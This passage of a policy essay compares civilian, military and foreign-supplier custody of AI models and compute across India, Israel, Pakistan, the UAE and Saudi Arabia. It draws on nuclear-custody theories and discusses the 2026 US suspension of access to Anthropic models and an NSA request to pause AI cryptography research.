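Earlier that year the defence ministry had announced an AI and Autonomy Administration inside the research directorate it runs with the army. This arrangement resembles the joint nuclear office that Moshe Arens accepted after the 1991 Gulf War, except that no civilian agency like the Minhal keeps the essential part. Officers can already run models on military computers without a technician from the prime minister's side.

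### Pakistan

Pakistan has the least computing power of the five, as far as the public record shows, and its armed forces have the clearest role. The air force opened its Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020. According to CAPSS's *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, the centre is transferring AI to the rest of the military. CAPSS also says Pakistan "appeared to" receive AI-backed targeting support during the fighting of May 2025, though as an Indian think tank it has reason to stress the danger.

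Civilian ministries formally lead Pakistan's other work on AI. In May 2025 the finance ministry announced that it would set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. The IT ministry wrote the national AI policy that the cabinet approved that July. But setting aside electricity does not guarantee that data centres will be built, and Pakistan has not trained a widely used large model.

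Foreign money for such projects often goes through the Special Investment Facilitation Council, created in 2023. The prime minister chairs it and the army chief has a seat. Anyone judging who controls AI in Pakistan would have to ask whether the council's civilian chair can refuse what the officers propose, as they would with the National Command Authority.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

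In the two Gulf monarchies, members of the ruling families have headed the main AI companies. The largest in the UAE is G42, whose chairman in 2025 was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. He also chaired the council that sets AI policy for Abu Dhabi, including the rules for G42.

G42 depends on American partners, which limits its freedom to act. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024 and took a seat on its board. In May 2025 G42 and OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI and the American company Oracle would operate. A state research institute developed the UAE's best-known models, the Falcon series, and has let anyone download many of them.

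Saudi Arabia created Humain in May 2025 as a company of its sovereign wealth fund, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. Humain took over the kingdom's Arabic language model, ALLaM, from a government data authority whose board he also chaired. He was also prime minister, and his brother was defence minister. Humain set a target of 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Each company's limit is close to the number of GPUs in India's subsidised scheme, but the GB300s are newer and much more powerful.

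| Country | Large computing centres | Models | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Private companies, with subsidies from the IT ministry | Private companies and university groups | Defence ministry bodies and a joint military headquarters |
| Israel | Mostly foreign companies | Private companies, and Unit 8200 for intelligence | Defence ministry and army |
| Pakistan | Few that are publicly known | No widely used large model | The armed forces, including an air force centre |
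| UAE | G42, with American operators | State research bodies and G42 | The president, as supreme commander |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain and foreign partners | Humain | The crown prince and the defence minister |

The entries for India come largely from official figures and replies in parliament. Those for the Gulf states come largely from announcements by companies and governments with an interest in looking ambitious, and those for Pakistan are the least certain.

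### When the holder is a foreign supplier

France helped Israel build the reactor at Dimona, but it could not switch off the weapons that Israel later made with the reactor's plutonium. An AI supplier may be able to cut off customers' access to a model that runs on the supplier's own computers, because the customers never have custody of it.

Indians discovered how much this matters on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was a letter to a single company and covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable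 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. That night the company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company complied but objected that the flaw was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things. India had no part in the dispute. The Wire cites a report that India had received access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, only days before.

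The licence requirement lasted 18 days. On 25 June Indian officials were reporting that the United States had assured India it would not abruptly cut off its access to AI, according to Times of India stories collected in OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). The United States had abruptly cut off that access less than two weeks earlier. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

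Yet India still did not have Mythos 5 in early July. Gupta attributes this to export restrictions that Washington had kept, which is hard to reconcile with the letter. The remaining obstacle may have been that Anthropic offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted partners, and only the programme's original members had access. Meanwhile, the IT ministry was testing critical software with other models, which the ministry's top civil servant rated at 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's ability.

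The cut-off had a lasting effect on India's policy debate. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a national fund of ₹500 billion a year and calls to use Chinese models instead. By November the government was considering asking defence and aerospace organisations to avoid foreign frontier models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026).

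India would still depend on other countries if it avoided foreign models, because its domestic ones run on imported chips. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* quotes a statement in which India's IT ministry acknowledged that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". But dependence on chips is less immediate, because a country that loses its supply can keep using the chips it has for years, whereas a supplier can end access to a hosted model in an evening. Model weights that a customer has already downloaded are the hardest to take back.

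Suppliers can also act without an order from their government. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's computers. A foreign company had limited an Israeli intelligence unit in a way that no Israeli court or minister had, and neither Israeli voters nor their government had chosen the people who made the decision. The limit was only partial, because the unit could move its data to another provider, and the *Guardian* reported that it quickly did.

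### What the three explanations predict

The explanations are about who keeps a dangerous capability, so they can be applied to AI if "custody" means possessing a model's weights and the computers that run it.

| Explanation | India | Israel | Pakistan | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-military balance | Civilians withhold the most capable models from officers | The army gets its own models | The army controls the most capable models | Rulers keep control through relatives |
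| Threat and technology | The military gets models it can run near the front | The same | The same | The same, if the rulers fear attack by Iran |
| Founders | The companies that train the models keep them | Companies and Unit 8200 each keep their own | The air force centre keeps what it builds | The ruling families' companies keep them |

For AI, the civil-military explanation fits everywhere except India, which was one of its better cases on nuclear weapons. The Indian government has let a joint military headquarters deal directly with Sarvam, without a civilian agency in between. One possible reason is that today's models do not give officers the kind of domestic power that civilians feared from the bomb. If so, the government can be expected to restrict military access more as models become more capable. An order that only civilians may hold the strongest Indian model would be good evidence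 that distrust of the military still influenced policy.

This explanation needs adjusting for the Gulf, whose rulers are not elected civilians facing a separate army. They have long put relatives in charge of the security services to prevent coups, and giving relatives the AI companies fits that habit. But the same families also run much of the economy, so a prince heading an AI company is weak evidence that the rulers fear their officers.

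Time pressure probably matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons in peacetime. India used AI for targeting in the May 2025 fighting with Pakistan, which CAPSS calls the first such use that India has officially acknowledged. A system that picks targets from drone pictures is of little use if it has to wait for a distant data centre, so troops need a copy of the model nearby. The threat explanation therefore predicts military custody of military models in all five countries, but it predicts very little about who will own the large data centres, which are far from the front and mostly do civilian work.

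The founders explanation fits India and the Gulf companies best at present, but this may not last. A warhead can stay in service for decades, and the people who built it remain the ones who know how to maintain it. Developers replace AI models within a year or two, so a government can change who holds its AI by buying the next model from someone else. Data centres and skilled staff are harder to replace, which suggests that early advantages will last longer for the owners of data centres than for the makers of any one model.

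None of the three explanations allows for a custodian outside the country. For India, all three would have predicted a domestic custodian for Mythos 5, but the model was on Anthropic's computers and the US Commerce Department decided who could use it. The explanations may still predict which Indians get access once a supplier grants it. They will become more useful if India and the others move their most important work to models they run themselves.

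### The American request to pause cryptography research

American companies make the models that the five countries want, but the US government does not have custody of them either. In December 2026 news organisations reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, had asked American AI companies to stop work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret.

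In July Anthropic published new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described them as no danger to systems in use. Later in the year researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The NSA would normally expect to find such weaknesses first. This time the researchers told the government and did not publish their methods.

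The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the companies would leave any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google had also paused, and one said that Anthropic had been holding off since October (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, found it unclear whether every company had complied.

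In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies neither confirmed nor denied a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and consulted officials on "what to disclose and when". They also defended the research, arguing that it gives defenders time to act and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing it.

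Officials' public descriptions of the danger did not agree. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA wrote on 2 December of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but said in a statement with two other federal bodies that day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if exploiting the weaknesses would take a lot of computing power. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

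According to Reuters, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important results first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" on code-breaking, though he called encryption a special case. Others doubt that such control is possible. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection in a headline: there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

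The objection is right about the long run, but the NSA may need only a few years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer encryption, which does not have these weaknesses, in the first half of 2027. Once most other organisations have done the same, the findings will be much less valuable to a thief, whereas a plutonium core will not lose its value in this way.

The US government already owned every warhead when its officials argued over custody in the 1950s, but in 2026 it had to ask AI companies for their cooperation. It still had some power over them, as the June letter to Anthropic showed, though that letter left the model weights with the company.

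An Indian or Saudi official who wanted a similar pause could ask a domestic company such as Sarvam or Humain. If the model ran on an American company's computers, the official would have to persuade that company or the US government, and neither would be obliged to agree.
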